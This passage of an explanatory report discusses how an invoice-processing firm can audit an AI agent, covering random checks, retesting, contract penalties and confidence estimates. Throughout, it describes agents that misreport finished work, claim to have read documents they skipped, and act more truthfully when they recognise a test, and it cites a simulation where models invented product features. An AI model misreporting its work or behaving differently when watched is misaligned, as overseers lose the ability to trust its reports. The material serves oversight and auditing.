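This asymmetry depends on how badly the agent failed. Suppose the firm thinks its agent is equally likely to be one that misreports 2% of the time everywhere or the one from the table, which misreports 40% of the time at work and recognises 90% of tests. The first has a 55% chance of passing and the second 29%. A clean record raises the probability that the firm has the better agent from 50% to 65%, while one or more misreports lower it to 39%. Both results are weak evidence, and so is a single misreport. The firm would need to see several misreports to rule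 out the better agent.

If the worse agent recognises every test, it always passes, while the better agent sometimes fails. A clean record then lowers the probability of having the better agent to 35%.

A failed test can also give a wrong idea of how often the problem will occur in real use. OpenAI's usual tests include prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency in real use changed by at least half, those prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the rebuilt conversations. Likewise, if the agent conceals the gap in half of the firm's batches with a missing document, the firm has found a real weakness, but not evidence that half of its ordinary summaries will be misleading.

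Other failures come from the test itself. A wrong answer key or a faulty log can make a truthful report look false (section 7), and a tool that works at the firm may be broken in the restored copy. The assumption that agents are more truthful when they recognize a test could also be wrong. An agent might skip test documents because they look invented, but read real ones carefully. Before rejecting an otherwise promising agent, the firm should check the failed runs for signs of these problems.

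### Random checks on live reports

Once the agent is at work, the firm can check reports the agent has already finished, so the agent has no test to recognise while writing them (section 8).

If 5% of the agent's claims are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Monthly summaries are too few for this, so the firm should check individual claims. Each month the agent reports in its summary that about 376 invoices matched, and the clerk can draw 60 of them at random. For each one, the clerk compares the documents again and checks whether the server recorded the agent's requests for them.

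Trusting the summary without checks would save the clerk 31 hours a month. Sixty checks at five minutes each take five hours, so the clerk still saves 26. Spreading the checks over four months would take less time each month, but a new problem could go unnoticed for much longer.

The checks must be random, because a clerk who picks suspicious invoices learns little about the rest. They should also cover every part of the month. If the agent skips documents only towards the end of a long batch, 60 checks from the first week will miss it. A sample that can detect false claims made once in 20 times is far too coarse for rare disasters such as a changed bank account, so the firm has to rely on permissions for those.

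### Retesting after a change

The firm should retest whenever the model, the harness, the instructions or the tools change, but it doesn't need to repeat the whole 76-hour protocol each time. Twenty ordinary batches would probably be enough to catch an agent that is as unreliable as those in OverclaimBench (section 6). After that, the clerk can watch the new version more closely at work.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends running the test suite before any change to the instructions reaches users, then giving the new version 5–10% of the traffic for a day or two and going back to the old one if the results get worse. At the invoice firm, 10% of the traffic is about two invoices a working day, so a day or two would be too short. The firm could instead give the new version 40 invoices over a month and have the clerk check them all, which would take a little over three hours.

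Reusing the same batches makes results easy to compare, but a vendor that sees the batches can tune the agent to pass. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a test that becomes a target may measure familiarity with the test. They propose treating each result as a profile of one version in one field of work. The firm could follow this by dating every result, naming the configuration and replacing some of the batches each time.

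### Logs and penalties in the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. The contract should give the firm access to the full log of tool calls, including those of subagents, for every real job. It should also require notice of changes and let the firm retest before accepting them. With the logs, the firm can check completion claims automatically (section 4) and use the clerk's time to check the matches themselves.

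The contract can also penalize the vendor for misreports. If the firm checks 60 of 376 claims, it catches about one false claim in six. An undetected gap costs $400 (section 7), so a penalty of about $2,500 for each confirmed misreport would make the vendor's expected cost per false claim equal to the harm.

Such a penalty gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent, but it may not affect the agent directly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which four language models wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented 63–80% of the features they added, even though they had been instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't verify the listings, so it lowered a seller's rating when complaints rose above a threshold, and a lower rating meant fewer sales.

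The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. It worked when the software also added a short note after each fall in the rating, telling the model to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have lowered them. When the note stayed in the model's memory, the invented share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. When the note did not stay in memory, the models started inventing features again once their ratings recovered.

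The threshold protected honest sellers from mistaken complaints. They lost no sales with it, but lost 9% of their sales under a fixed penalty without a threshold. A contract should similarly penalise only misreports that a person has confirmed.

These were older models in a simulation, and inventing product features differs from misreporting work. An agent penalized for misreports might also learn to avoid only those that someone notices. The firm should therefore base penalties on random checks rather than complaints, and retest the agent whenever it gets a new note.

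### Confidence estimates from the full record of a run

Random checks find problems only as often as they occur. The firm could find more with the same effort by checking the results most likely to be wrong, but the agent's own forecasts may not be good enough to identify them. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole run instead of asking the agent.

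The method computes 48 features from the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote. These features include how confidence changed from step to step, how unstable it was within a step, and how the run began and ended. A simple statistical model, trained on runs with known outcomes, turns the features into a probability.

| Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, full record | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, full record |
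|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.196 | 0.140 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.523 | 0.213 |
| Very hard exam questions (HLE) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.531 | 0.090 |

The AUROC is a fairer comparison than the Brier score, because the trained method learned from past outcomes how often the agent succeeds, while the agent's stated confidence was not adjusted in this way. On the hardest questions, the Brier score improved greatly but the ranking barely improved, so most of that gain probably came from recalibration.

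The method also has to be trained on similar work. It reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the science questions after training on the short factual questions, compared with 0.71 after training on science questions. The invoice firm would need its own labelled runs, though perhaps not many, since the method beat more complex ones with 100 to 400 runs. The larger obstacle is that only a fraction of public endpoints reveal the probabilities, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* notes, so the firm would have to ask for them in the contract.

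With such estimates, the clerk could add 20 checks a month on the invoices with the lowest chance of success. These checks should not replace the 60 random ones, because the estimates predict whether the work is right, and an agent can get an invoice right without opening the delivery note it claims to have read.
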